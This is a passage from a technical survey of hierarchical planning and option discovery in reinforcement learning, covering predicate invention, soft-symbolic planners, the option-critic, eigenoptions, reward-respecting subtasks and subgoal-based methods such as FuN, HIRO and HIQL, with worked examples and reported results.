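Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can suggest predicates that a person would recognise. If a robot picks up a cup once and fails the next time, although all current predicates had the same values both times, some fact that distinguishes the two cases must be missing, perhaps that the gripper was already full. *SkillWrapper* (2025) prompts a model to compare such pairs. The target predicates in its examples include "the gripper is empty", "the plate is dirty" and "the lid is off". The model must also judge from camera images whether each predicate is true. A preliminary test of this ability used only 15 images from two robots, so it can't establish how often a wrong judgement would make a long plan fail.

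*ExoPredicator* (2025) separates suggesting predicates from choosing them. A vision-language model proposes concepts from a recorded trajectory, and a second stage turns them into short Python programs. The system then keeps the subset of predicates that lets a planner use little computation to find plans similar to successful demonstrations, so useless proposals do little harm. However, people supply the goal predicate and the programming interface for objects, and the experiments simplify perception.

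These systems use the model's general knowledge instead of a hand-written vocabulary. Finding a rich enough set of predicates is still particularly hard, according to *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025). Even when the vocabulary is given, vision-language models that write planning files often fail to perceive relations in the scene, as *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) found.

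### Letting gradients reach perception

Rounding the symbols blocks the gradient, so the network that reads the image can't learn from a failed plan. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) therefore keeps the symbols soft throughout planning. Ye and colleagues' planner, Dylan, also uses soft logic, but it receives its symbols directly from the environment.

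In Blocksworld, a perception network estimates F[x, y], the degree of belief that block x rests on y, which is either another block or the table. A block is clear to the extent that nothing rests on it:

clear(x) = product over all other blocks z of (1 − F[z, x])

To move x onto another block y, both must be clear. The planner multiplies the probability it gives to this move by clear(x) and clear(y), then applies a further factor so that only one block moves at a time. The result, g, is the share of the move that takes effect, and the new state is

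F_new[x, y] = (1 − m) F[x, y] + g

where m is the total share of all moves of x. If block b rests on c with a belief of 0.9, then clear(c) is at most 0.1. Even a strong preference for moving c has little effect until the plan moves b away. Gradient descent adjusts the preferences over three steps at a time. The system then executes the chosen moves and plans again.

The same gradients can also update the perception network during planning. Wei and AbdAlmageed tested this on 100 problems with blurred images. The system solved 59 when the perception network was fixed and 83 when gradients updated it. On clear images, both versions solved all 100. Because the system could also lower its loss by misreading the start image as the goal, an additional penalty keeps the network's readings close to the original ones. The result supports the idea that a planning loss can correct perception, although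 it covers only one kind of image damage in one simple domain.

The soft planner solved all 40 of Latplan's Blocksworld problems, while Latplan solved 33. But Latplan had to learn the rules from images, whereas Wei and AbdAlmageed wrote them by hand. The next table compares the soft planner with o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024 that is far from current. The problems come from PlanBench, a test of planning in language models.

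| Domain | Soft planner | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 596 of 600 | 587 of 600 |
| Logistics (transporting goods) | 196 of 200 | 188 of 200 |
| Sokoban | 33 of 55 | 7 of 55 |

All four Blocksworld failures involved five blocks, the largest number tested. None of the soft planner's plans contained an illegal move. In every failure, including the 22 in Sokoban, it didn't reach the goal.

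A classical planner can guarantee the shortest plan in its model, but a planner that uses soft symbols gives up that guarantee. On PlanBench, only 59% of the soft planner's valid Blocksworld plans were the shortest possible. Planning further ahead helped only up to a point. On a separate set of 150 problems, success rose from 72% with one-step windows to 100% with three steps, then fell to 85% with five. This resembles the trouble that gradient search has with long rollouts, even though the rules here are correct. On problems this small, an ordinary symbolic planner with the same rules and a correct reading of the image could search exhaustively, so soft symbols would be useful mainly when images are hard to read.

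## Subpolicies, called options, as the steps of a plan

A symbolic planner chooses between skills such as "fetch the key", each of which takes many time steps but counts as one step of the plan. In most of the systems above, people programmed or demonstrated the skills. Reinforcement learning has a formal description of a skill, called an option. A planner can use options without symbols, and researchers have worked for more than two decades on systems that discover options themselves.

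### The parts of an option and its model

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three parts:

- a start set, which contains the states in which the option may begin
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs
- a stopping rule β(s), which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching state s

The option "open the door" can start wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. Unlike a fixed sequence of movements, the policy can react if the hand slips. A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can combine primitive actions and longer options in the same plan.

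To plan with an option, the planner needs to know what the option will bring in and where it will end. Let k be the number of steps that option o runs when it starts in state s. The model has a reward part and a transition part:

r(s, o) = E[ r[1] + γ r[2] + … + γ^(k−1) r[k] ]

p(s′ | s, o) = Σ over k of γ^k × Pr(o stops in s′ after k steps)

Suppose "walk to the door" always reaches the door, in 8 steps half of the time and in 12 steps otherwise. With γ = 0.9, p for the door is 0.5 × 0.9^8 + 0.5 × 0.9^12, or about 0.36. This isn't a probability, since the robot is certain to arrive. It is the factor by which the planner multiplies the value of standing at the door, so it already accounts for the delay. Planning then uses the same equation as for single actions:

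V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

If the option models are correct, the plan achieves its computed value on average. Sutton, Precup and Singh point out that methods that merge states generally can't guarantee this. The computed value may still be lower than the best possible one, because a planner restricted to a few options can't produce every behavior that is possible with single actions.

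### Forty sweeps or four

In a corridor where the goal is 40 cells from the start, a planner that uses one-cell moves needs 40 sweeps of dynamic programming to compute the start's value, because each sweep carries correct values only one cell further from the goal. If the floor has a mark every ten cells and the planner also has an option that walks towards the goal and stops at the next mark, the first sweep covers the last ten cells and the fourth reaches the start. Wan and Sutton (2022) note in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* that, in the deterministic case, the number of sweeps equals the number of options that the final policy executes.

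Options also shorten rollouts. A rollout through the corridor applies the model four times instead of 40, so the model receives its own output as input three times instead of 39. But each prediction covers a longer stretch and may have a larger error. The model also becomes outdated when the option's policy changes.

Sutton, Precup and Singh tested the idea in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a move goes in the intended direction two times out of three. They built eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, two sweeps with these options gave an optimal policy for the whole grid. After two sweeps with single moves, most cells still had a value of zero. The option sweeps also took less computation, because each cell had two options with two possible endings each, instead of four actions with four outcomes each.

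When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never solve the task, since none of them stops there. With the single moves added, the values were nearly right everywhere after four sweeps.

Too many options can make planning slower. In the corridor, planning with two single moves takes 40 sweeps × 40 cells × 2 moves = 3,200 evaluations. Adding the walking option reduces this to 4 × 40 × 3 = 480. Adding 50 useless options as well raises the total to 4 × 40 × 53 = 8,480. Researchers had already encountered this "utility problem" with fixed action sequences.

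An agent can interrupt an option before it ends. At every step, it can compare the value of continuing, Q(s, o), with the value of choosing again, V(s), and stop the option if choosing again is worth more. Sutton, Precup and Singh prove that this never makes the agent's behaviour worse. Later work used the same comparison to learn when options should stop.

### The option-critic and its degenerate options

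Building options by hand doesn't explain how a system could find its own. A grid with 72 cells and four moves has 4^72 deterministic policies and 2^72 stopping rules that either always or never stop in each cell. Combining them gives about 10^65 possible options, almost all of them useless.

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, let the task reward shape the options by gradient descent, so the user only has to set their number. This works because the stopping rule is a probability, which can change smoothly. When the agent arrives in state s′ while option o is running, its expected return is

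U(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) V(s′)

The slope of U with respect to the stopping probability β(s′) is V(s′) − Q(s′, o). Suppose continuing the option is worth Q(s′, o) = 5 and choosing again is worth V(s′) = 6. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 then raises U from 5.2 to 5.3, so training raises the stopping probability. If continuing is worth 7 instead, the same change lowers U from 6.8 to 6.7, so training lowers the probability. A second gradient adjusts the policies inside the options, making an action more likely if it improves the return of the whole task.

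In the four-room grid, the option-critic learned about as fast as methods that use only single actions. After 1,000 episodes, Bacon and colleagues moved the goal, and the option-critic recovered faster than two of those methods. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

However, the return does not reward an option for lasting. If the agent always chooses the option with the highest value, then V(s′) is the maximum of Q(s′, o) over all options, and continuing can never be worth more than choosing again. The gradient can then raise the stopping probability but never lower it. In any state where another option has a slightly higher estimated value, even because of an estimation error, training makes the current option more likely to stop, until options last a single step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) argues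 more generally that options trained only for return tend to disappear because single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally.

*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) therefore introduces a deliberation cost η, so that switching options is worthwhile only if the value of choosing again exceeds the value of continuing by at least η. This can cause the opposite problem, which is options that are too long. If every choice of an option carries a penalty of 0.01, crossing the corridor with four ten-cell options incurs a total penalty of 0.04, while a single 40-cell option incurs only 0.01. Wan and Sutton point out that with only one task, the best strategy under a deliberation cost is to learn one option that solves the entire task. That option is of little use for any other goal.

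Their remedy is to train on more tasks than there are options. The agent then can't reserve a separate option for each task, so it does best with options that cover the parts the solutions share. In one example, the agent starts in the left-hand room and the four possible goals are in the right-hand room. A good option takes the agent through the hallway and stops one cell beyond it, where the routes to the goals divide. In a variant of the four-room grid, planning with the learned options took as little computation as planning with two hand-designed options.

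### Bottlenecks and eigenoptions

Other methods derive options from the layout of the environment, without using the task reward. A bottleneck is a state that many routes have to pass through, such as a doorway. A bottleneck option takes the agent there by the shortest path, and can be trained by subtracting one point for each step until the agent arrives.

Eigenoptions come from the graph of the environment, in which states are nodes and possible moves are links. The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − W, where W records the strength of each link and D the total strength of the links at each node. Its eigenvectors assign a number to every state. Those with the smallest eigenvalues, apart from a constant one, change slowly from state to state and capture the large-scale layout. For a corridor of three cells, the slowest-changing eigenvector is (1, 0, −1). An eigenoption receives the change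 in this number as its reward,

reward = e(s′) − e(s)

Without discounting, the rewards along a path add up to the difference between the numbers at its end and its start, so the option travels to wherever the number is highest. In the corridor, that is the left end, and the option for the reversed eigenvector goes to the right end. In two rooms joined by a door, the slowest-changing eigenvector separates the rooms, so its options take the agent from one room to the other, whereas a bottleneck option would stop in the doorway.

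*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) applied this idea to game images. Its agent, Wayfarer, trains one network to estimate the slow features, another to learn two options for each feature (one that raises it and one that lowers it), and a third to choose between options and single actions. All three learn together while the agent plays. But a timer on the screen also changes slowly, and an option could collect reward from it without doing anything. Wayfarer therefore also trains its features to predict the agent's actions, an approach similar to the inverse-dynamics loss that prevented slow-feature collapse on robot video.

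On ten Atari games that are hard to explore or reward actions only much later, Wayfarer achieved the best results so far among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. It improved most in games like Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. But Wayfarer doesn't plan with its options, because it learns no model of what they do. Such a model would also have to be updated as the options change throughout training. The agent seems to use options mostly at the edge of what it has explored and single actions in familiar places.

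The number of options can also grow too large. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, observe that many discovery methods define each subgoal as a complete state. An option for reaching a ladder might then also require an enemy to be in a particular place, so it works in only a few situations and the agent needs many more options for the others. Their method picks a few relevant features for each subgoal, which lets an option apply more widely. They report rapid exploration in three image-based environments with sparse rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge.

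### Subtasks that respect the reward

An option that helps an agent explore may still be a bad step in a plan. The shortest path to a doorway could lead through a swamp, and a planner that cares about staying dry would rarely choose it. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train each option on the real task reward plus a value for the state where the option stops:

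maximise E[ r[1] + γ r[2] + … + γ^(k−1) ( r[k] + z(s[k]) ) ]

z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ − w) x(s)

Here v(s) is the current estimate of the state's value on the main task, and x(s) is a feature that the option should attain, such as "the agent is in the hallway". The number w is the feature's current weight in that estimate, and w̄ is a more optimistic weight. If z equaled v, the option would solve the main task again. The bonus (w̄ − w) x(s) prepares the agent for times when the feature is worth more than it is now.

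They tested this in a grid of two rooms. Between the start and the hallway lies a field of cells where each step carries a penalty of one point. With w̄ = 1, the option learned to walk around the field. With w̄ = 100, it took the shortest path straight through. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces a bonus of 100 by about one point, which is as much as the penalty for a step through the field.

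The procedure has four steps, abbreviated STOMP: pose a subtask, learn an option that solves it, learn a model of the option, and plan with the model. In the two-room grid, planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster than planning with single actions. Adding the shortest-path option instead made planning slower than with single actions alone, because the planner had to evaluate one more choice in every cell, and that choice rarely helped.

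A larger test used four rooms, random slips and four options of each kind. The planner always had the single actions as well. Sutton, Machado and colleagues measured how quickly the estimated value of the start state rose as the planner evaluated more options and actions.

| Options added to the single actions | What the options are trained for | Progress of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting | Task reward plus a bonus for stopping in a hallway | Fastest |
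| Shortest-path | Reaching a hallway in few steps | Second |
| Eigenoptions | Raising a number from the graph of the environment | Third |
| Option-critic | Task reward | Slowest of the four |
| None | – | Slower than eigenoptions at first, slightly ahead of all at the end |

Single actions finished with a small lead, but this may not mean much, because the test tracked estimated values, and many of these ended up slightly above the highest possible value. Good options clearly made planning faster, though the comparison counts only planning, not the experience needed to learn the options and their models. People also chose which features the system should attain (the hallways), so the subtasks only partly solve the problem of discovery.

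The option-critic did poorly even though it also uses the task reward. Its options reliably reached the goal from the start state, but some behaved almost at random away from the usual route, because the method learns only from states the agent visits. The planner updated states all over the grid, including those where the options were bad.

### OaK: a proposal and its parts

Sutton has since proposed an agent called OaK, for "options and knowledge", that would run this procedure continually. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's summary of a talk by Sutton, lists three special properties. Every component keeps learning for as long as the agent runs. Each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns. The agent also keeps creating new abstractions by constructing features for the subtasks to attain and then applying STOMP.

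The 2022 experiments ran the four STOMP steps only one after another, in small grids with a separate feature for each cell and fixed learning rates. Sutton, Machado and colleagues left several parts to future work: running the steps simultaneously, using features from a deep network, and finding a way for planning to influence which features the agent constructs, so that useless ones disappear. They also considered methods for deciding which states to update during planning as "yet to be invented".

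Wayfarer does part of the remaining work by constructing features from images and learning options for them while it plays. But it doesn't go on to learn option models and plan with them, and its options ignore the task reward.

### Learning options and their world model together

Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, focus on those later steps. Their system, AgentOWL, receives a list of goals, such as touching a particular ladder or key in an Atari game, and trains a neural option for each one. Each option can call the ones learned before it.

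The world model predicts which goals will hold when an option stops. It consists of short Python programs written by a language model, and gradient descent adjusts each program's weight. The initial weights favour the assumption that an option achieves its own goal and changes little else, a soft version of the STRIPS rule that anything not listed among an action's effects stays the same. This starting assumption lets the model learn from little data.

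To plan several options in a row, an agent must predict more than a list of goals, because the effect of the next option may depend on details that the list leaves out. AgentOWL fills in those details by drawing from its past experience a complete state that fits the predicted list. This is exact only if the missing details don't affect what happens next.

The system then uses reinforcement learning inside the world model to find a policy over options. At first, this policy guides all of the agent's behaviour in the real game. A second policy learns from the resulting experience and gradually takes over, so errors in the model do no lasting harm. If none of the existing options for a goal works well enough, a language model suggests an intermediate goal, and AgentOWL trains a new option that starts where that intermediate goal is reached.

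Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, and counted an option as mastered when at least half of its last 100 attempts succeeded. Methods without a hierarchy were ahead early in training but levelled off because they never happened to perform the long action sequences that the harder goals require. AgentOWL eventually mastered the most options, and a version with the hierarchy but no world model did worse.

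A further test in Private Eye moved the agent to a new starting place. AgentOWL reached three goals it already knew in 2%, 1% and 26% of attempts. After it had learned one more option, which led back to the usual start, it reached all three every time without further training. A network that receives the goal as an extra input, but has no options or world model, always failed. The test favoured options, since a single new one was enough to return the agent to a familiar problem.

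AgentOWL receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, not images. People also chose its goals and ordered them by difficulty. Piriyakulkij and colleagues warn that the system can fail at a hard goal if it hasn't first learned the easier ones that lead to it. Training also takes more computation as the number of goals grows.

### Internal RL: options inside a sequence model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in the Google study *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They look for options in the activations of a network that has learned to imitate. Their method, called internal RL, has three stages.

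The experiments used two environments in which an agent must visit coloured cells in a given order. The first is a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours, four walls and a limit of 100 moves. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant must cross a 4 × 4 grid with four colours and one wall. Each action sets the torques of its eight joints, and it has at most 500 time steps. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt, and the only reward is one point for completing the whole sequence.

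A sequence model first learns to predict the next action and observation in recordings of expert agents. The recordings contain no rewards or goal labels. In the grid, every training task has three subgoals, each a fixed pair of colours, while the test task has six subgoals. The ant trains on sequences of three colours and is tested on sequences of four. In both cases, none of the transitions between subgoals in the test task occur in the training tasks.

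Although the model only predicts one step at a time, its activations came to represent the agent's current subgoal. A linear probe on the grid model identified the subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards. The probe's confidence increased as the agent moved, which makes sense because the first few steps are often the same for several goals.

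The researchers then tested whether these activations could steer the model. They trained one matrix U for each subgoal and applied it in the middle of the network,

e ← e + U e

where e is the vector of activations. When they switched between these controllers in the right order by hand, the otherwise unchanged model completed the new, longer sequences with a high success rate.

**Learning when to switch.** In the second stage, another network, the metacontroller, has to find the controllers without labels. The sequence model stays frozen. At every time step, the metacontroller proposes a code z_new and computes

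z[t] = β[t] z_new + (1 − β[t]) z[t−1]

and a small decoder turns z[t] into the matrix U. If β is 0, the old controller stays in place, and if β is 1, a new one takes over. So β acts as the stopping rule of an option, and the frozen model under a fixed controller acts as its policy.

The metacontroller is trained to make the experts' actions easier to predict. During training, the part that proposes codes can use the whole recording, including the future, because an agent's goal often becomes clear only later. The part that computes β uses only the past, so it can also be used when the agent acts. An additional penalty limits how much information the codes carry, so new information has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Most of this information is needed when the subgoal changes.

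After training, β was almost always close to either 0 or 1, and it switched almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. This worked only with a frozen sequence model. When both networks trained together, they usually ended up with a single switch at the start of the sequence, so one option again filled the whole episode.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning over controllers, a new policy learns to choose the codes from the reward alone. It chooses a code only when the metacontroller signals a switch. If the switches come at the right moments, the test task takes six choices in the grid instead of up to 100 moves, and four choices for the ant instead of up to 500 joint commands.

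Kobayashi and colleagues compared this with four other methods, each of which had a million episodes to learn the test task.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal RL | High success rate in both environments |
| Reinforcement learning on single actions, starting from the same sequence model | No learning; about one random attempt in a million succeeds |
| Internal RL with a new code at every time step | Some early successes, but no learning from them |
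| Internal RL with both networks trained together | Success close to zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method that divides recordings into segments | Success close to zero |

The second row uses a variant of GRPO, a standard method for training language models by reinforcement learning. It fails because random changes to single actions almost never produce a complete new sequence of subgoals, so the learner gets hardly any reward to learn from. The third row suggests that better exploration isn't enough. With a choice at every time step, the learner still can't tell which of its many choices led to the reward. For the ant, success rates are relative to the expert, which completed only 70% of the test tasks.

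The individual controllers often fail. When the researchers made the ant use a code for one colour partway through a run, the share of runs that reached that colour rose from 23% to 36%. For moves between colours that never appeared in the training tasks, the share rose from 10% to 24%. The researchers had collected these codes from random trials, and the policy trained in the last stage can choose better ones.

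The tasks also suit the method unusually well. Kobayashi and colleagues built them as sequences of subgoals, and the experts' recordings consist of exactly these steps. They caution that the large advantage comes from a controlled setting and leave larger models and tasks, including reasoning in language models, to future work. The metacontroller also needed cleaner demonstrations than the sequence model did.

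The top level of internal RL is a policy that picks the next controller without comparing predicted outcomes. A planner could search over the controllers only if the system also had a model of where each one leads. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that learning to predict actions is part of what allows a system to split a task into subgoals, a problem LeCun's proposal left open. Their system finds the split without labels, but from the behaviour of experts who were already pursuing those subgoals.

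## Subgoals passed from a high-level policy to a low-level one

In internal RL, the high-level policy chooses codes, and the only way to find out what behaviour a code produces is to try it. In an older design, the high-level policy chooses a subgoal, usually a state, and a low-level policy tries to reach it. The subgoal is defined independently of the low-level policy's behaviour, so the agent can measure how close it came.

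The scheme runs in cycles of k steps. At the start of a cycle, the high-level policy reads the state and outputs a subgoal g. For the next k steps, the low-level policy receives both the state and g, chooses the primitive actions, and earns a reward for approaching g. The high-level policy earns the task reward collected during the cycle, and learns from a one-line summary:

( s[t], g, r[t] + … + r[t+k−1], s[t+k] )

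With k = 10, a 500-step task takes 50 high-level decisions. A single low-level network can serve every subgoal, whereas each option often has its own policy. As in internal RL, neither level plans in this basic form.

### From feudal managers to latent subgoals

| System | Subgoal | What trains the low level | What trains the high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal reinforcement learning, 1992 | A move between regions of a maze | Reward for obeying | Reward from the level above |
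| FeUdal Networks, 2017 | A direction in a learned latent space | Movement in that direction, plus task reward | Task reward |
| HIRO, 2018 | A change in the raw state | Closeness to the target | Task reward, with relabelled past subgoals |
| Director, 2022 | A latent state of a world model | Similarity to the target in imagined rollouts | Task reward and an exploration bonus in imagined rollouts |
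| HIQL, 2023 | A compressed description of a state k steps ahead | Recorded actions that lead towards the subgoal | Recorded states that lie nearer the goal |

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) built a hierarchy of managers for a simple maze. Under their principle of reward hiding, a manager must reward a sub-manager for carrying out a command, even if the command was a mistake. If a manager orders a move north when the goal lies to the south, the sub-manager that goes north still earns its reward, and only the manager goes unrewarded. Each level therefore learns from its own errors. The system explored the maze more efficiently than flat Q-learning, which learns a value for every action in every state.

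In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) used neural networks for both levels, but the high level chose from a given set of goals. They also tested the idea without networks on a chain of six states. The agent starts in the second state, and a move to the right fails half the time. Leaving at the left end gives a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the right end first, and 0.01 otherwise. The Q-learning agent ended up collecting only 0.01, while the agent with subgoals averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even a perfect agent reaches the right end in only one attempt out of five.

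FeUdal Networks (FuN) learn the subgoal space. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, call the two levels Manager and Worker. The Manager encodes the observation as a latent state s[t] and outputs a direction g[t]. The Worker earns extra reward when the latent state moves that way. Training changes the Manager's weights along

advantage × gradient of cos( s[t+k] − s[t], g[t] )

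where the advantage is the return minus the expected return, and cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. After a better result than expected, the subgoal turns towards the direction in which the agent really moved. After a worse one, it turns away.

FuN is differentiable throughout, so gradients could have flowed from the Worker's actions into the Manager's subgoals. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked these gradients because the subgoals would otherwise become internal variables with no meaning as directions. A version trained strictly end to end, with the Manager learning through the Worker and no extra reward, did significantly worse. In Montezuma's Revenge, FuN solved the first room in under 200 million steps, while a recurrent network without a hierarchy needed more than 300 million. The recurrent network did better in Alien, Seaquest and Breakout.

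A learned latent space keeps changing during training, and so does the meaning of a direction in it. HIRO, the system introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses the raw state instead, such as the position and joint angles of a simulated ant. The subgoal is a desired change in that state, and the low level's reward is

reward = −‖ s[t] + g[t] − s[t+1] ‖

After each step, the remaining subgoal becomes s[t] + g[t] − s[t+1], which keeps the target in place. If the subgoal is 5 metres to the right and the ant moves 1 metre that way, 4 metres remain and the reward is −4. The low level gets this signal from the first step, before the high level has learned anything. HIRO reached the end of a U-shaped maze in 99% of trials, while a variant with learned latent subgoals never reached it. That variant was FuN's idea rebuilt inside HIRO and tested on low-dimensional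 states, so the result is little evidence of how learned subgoals would perform with images.

Pixel values make poor subgoals, so Director, built by Danijar Hafner and colleagues in 2022, uses the latent states of a world model instead. Its high-level policy picks only a short discrete code, and a decoder trained on states from the agent's experience expands the code into a full latent state. Both policies train on imagined rollouts.

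HIQL, by Seohong Park and colleagues, learns from a fixed set of recordings. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, describe how it derives both policies from one value function V(s, g), which is higher the sooner the agent can get from s to g. Take a recorded state s and the state w that followed k steps later. The progress made is

A = V(w, g) − V(s, g)

The high-level policy learns to output w, and each training example has a weight that grows exponentially with A. The low-level policy learns to imitate the recorded action, with each example weighted similarly by its progress towards w.

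This split makes good choices easier to recognise. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99 and the goal is 500 steps away. A step forward and a step back differ in value by only 0.00013, which an error in V can easily hide. If the low level gets the same reward for reaching a subgoal 25 steps away, they differ by 0.016, about 120 times as much. The high level compares states 25 steps closer to the goal or further from it, which differ in value by 0.0033.

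### Why the high level's old data mislead it

In most of these systems, both levels learn at the same time, which causes a problem for the high level:

1. Early in training, the high-level policy outputs "5 metres right". The low-level policy can hardly walk, and the ant ends up 1 metre to the left.
2. The agent stores the subgoal "5 metres right" together with this outcome and its low reward.
3. The low-level policy learns to walk. The same subgoal now takes the ant 5 metres to the right.
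4. The high-level policy trains on the stored record and learns that "5 metres right" leads to the left and pays little. It avoids a subgoal that would now work.

As the low-level policy learns, the same subgoal from the high-level policy leads to different results. An agent can deal with this by learning only from fresh experience, as FuN does, but it then needs much more experience.

HIRO keeps the old experience and changes the subgoal in the record. It looks for a subgoal g̃ for which the current low-level policy π would have taken the actions that the old one took, and scores each candidate by

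score(g̃) = −½ Σ ‖ a[i] − π(s[i], g̃[i]) ‖²

where the sum runs over the k steps of the cycle. There are ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that really occurred, and eight random variations on that change. In the example, "1 metre left" would probably win. The record then links that subgoal to a move of 1 metre left and a low reward, which is roughly what the current low-level policy would produce. The stored states, actions and rewards stay the same.

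HIRO often did quite well without relabelling, but relabelling clearly helped on the two hardest tasks, including one where the ant has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it. Freezing a pretrained low-level policy also removes the problem. That worked better in a simple collecting task but worse in the harder mazes, where the ant needs new movements as it reaches new places.

Relabelling is only approximate. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that the current low-level policy can't reproduce the old actions exactly, so from the second step on it would visit states that differ from the stored ones, and the mismatch grows over the cycle. Its method rolls out the current policy in a learned world model for each candidate subgoal.

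Director needs relabelling less because its imagined rollouts always use the current low-level policy, though they depend on the world model being accurate. In HIQL, the subgoal in each training example is a state that the recorded trajectory reached, so the subgoal always matches the outcome. At run time, the low-level policy may still fail to reach the subgoal it is given.

### Subgoals that cannot be reached

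A high-level policy can also output a subgoal that no low-level policy could reach. In one set of simulated mazes, the state of the humanoid robot has 69 numbers, and many combinations of them don't correspond to any posture the robot can take. Zhou and Kao found that HIQL learned nothing useful in the largest mazes when it had to predict these raw states. HIQL avoids this problem by using compressed subgoals, which are easier to predict. But when Zhou and Kao trained their own method's low-level policy on the same compressed subgoals, it did worse than with full states, because compression discards detail that the low-level policy needs.

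One remedy is to penalize the high-level policy when the low-level policy misses a subgoal. Hierarchical actor-critic, a method by Andrew Levy and colleagues, does this in occasional tests, during which the low-level policy runs without random exploration. The high-level policy learns from these penalties which subgoals the low-level policy can reach, but only for the kinds of subgoal it has tested.

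Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studies planners that generate their own target states and finds that most accept these targets without checking them. Zhao calls the resulting behaviour delusional, and distinguishes targets that can never occur, such as an agent inside a wall, from targets that are only temporarily out of reach, such as a room behind a locked door.

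Zhao's remedy is a learned feasibility evaluator, which lets the planner reject bad targets before acting on them. One way to define such an evaluator is the probability F(s, g, h) that the low-level policy gets from s to g within h steps:

F(s, g, h) = 1 if s meets g, otherwise the average of F(s′, g, h − 1)

with F = 0 if no steps remain and s doesn't meet g. A network can learn this from ordinary one-step experience. The choice of training targets matters, though. A common shortcut labels each recording with a state that the agent reached later in it, and a network trained only on those labels never sees an impossible target. It may then rate one as easy. The training data should therefore include targets that the agent's own generator proposes.

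Zhao reports significant improvements in several kinds of planning agent. Zhao's system uses its estimate to discard subgoals. Schmidhuber's 1991 system had an evaluator that estimated much the same quantity, but it used the gradient of that estimate to adjust the subgoals.

### Searching among remembered states

An agent can avoid impossible subgoals by choosing only states it has already visited. Search on the Replay Buffer, a 2019 method by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, does this. The agent first learns a value function with a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, so −V(s, g) estimates the number of steps from s to g. It then treats a sample of remembered states as the nodes of a graph and links two nodes if the estimated distance between them is short. A shortest-path algorithm finds a route through the graph, and the low-level policy heads for the first waypoint.

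This is a real planner, and it uses the learned distance only over short stretches, where that distance tends to be most accurate. The distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back, unlike the symmetric step distances of Singh and of Yu and Ye. Agents using this method solved tasks of more than a hundred steps in which they were rewarded only for reaching the goal.

The search also exploits errors in the learned distances. A graph with 1,000 nodes has 999,000 ordered pairs. If the network wrongly rates one distant pair in 10,000 as close, the graph contains about 100 false shortcuts, and a shortest-path search will use any that make the route look shorter. This is the same problem as model exploitation, but with a learned distance in place of a world model. Eysenbach and colleagues combined several value networks to make such errors rarer.

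Remembered states are of little use in a building the agent has never seen. Zhao's Skipper framework therefore generates its waypoints and estimates the links between them. This helps in unfamiliar environments but reintroduces the risk of impossible subgoals.

### Is it the hierarchy that helps?

In a fully observed Markov decision process, some flat policy is always optimal, so a hierarchy can help only by making a good policy easier to find. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang et al., 2019) studies how it does so, using four tasks in which a simulated ant crosses mazes or pushes blocks. Flat agents made almost no progress on these tasks in 10 million steps.

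In the first experiment, a flat "shadow" agent trained alongside HIRO. It drew 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own, so it didn't have to explore alone. When its learning targets added up the rewards of three steps instead of one, it roughly matched HIRO on three tasks and fell slightly behind in the maze. Flat agents that used multi-step rewards but not HIRO's data still failed, because they lacked good experience rather than a second level.

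Next they gave flat agents better ways to explore. One method, Explore & Exploit, trains one policy on the task reward and another to reach random goals. Every few steps, the agent picks the first policy with 80% probability and the second otherwise. Explore & Exploit matched HIRO on three tasks. Another method trains five policies on the task reward and picks one at random every few steps. It also matched HIRO on three tasks. Keeping one policy for several steps was nearly always better than switching at every step.

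Cycle length mattered less than the usual argument for hierarchy suggests. Training the high level on single steps hurt performance in two tasks, but all longer cycles worked about equally well. Similarly, Vezhnevets and colleagues had found that cutting the Manager's horizon to one step hurt FuN less than most of their other changes.

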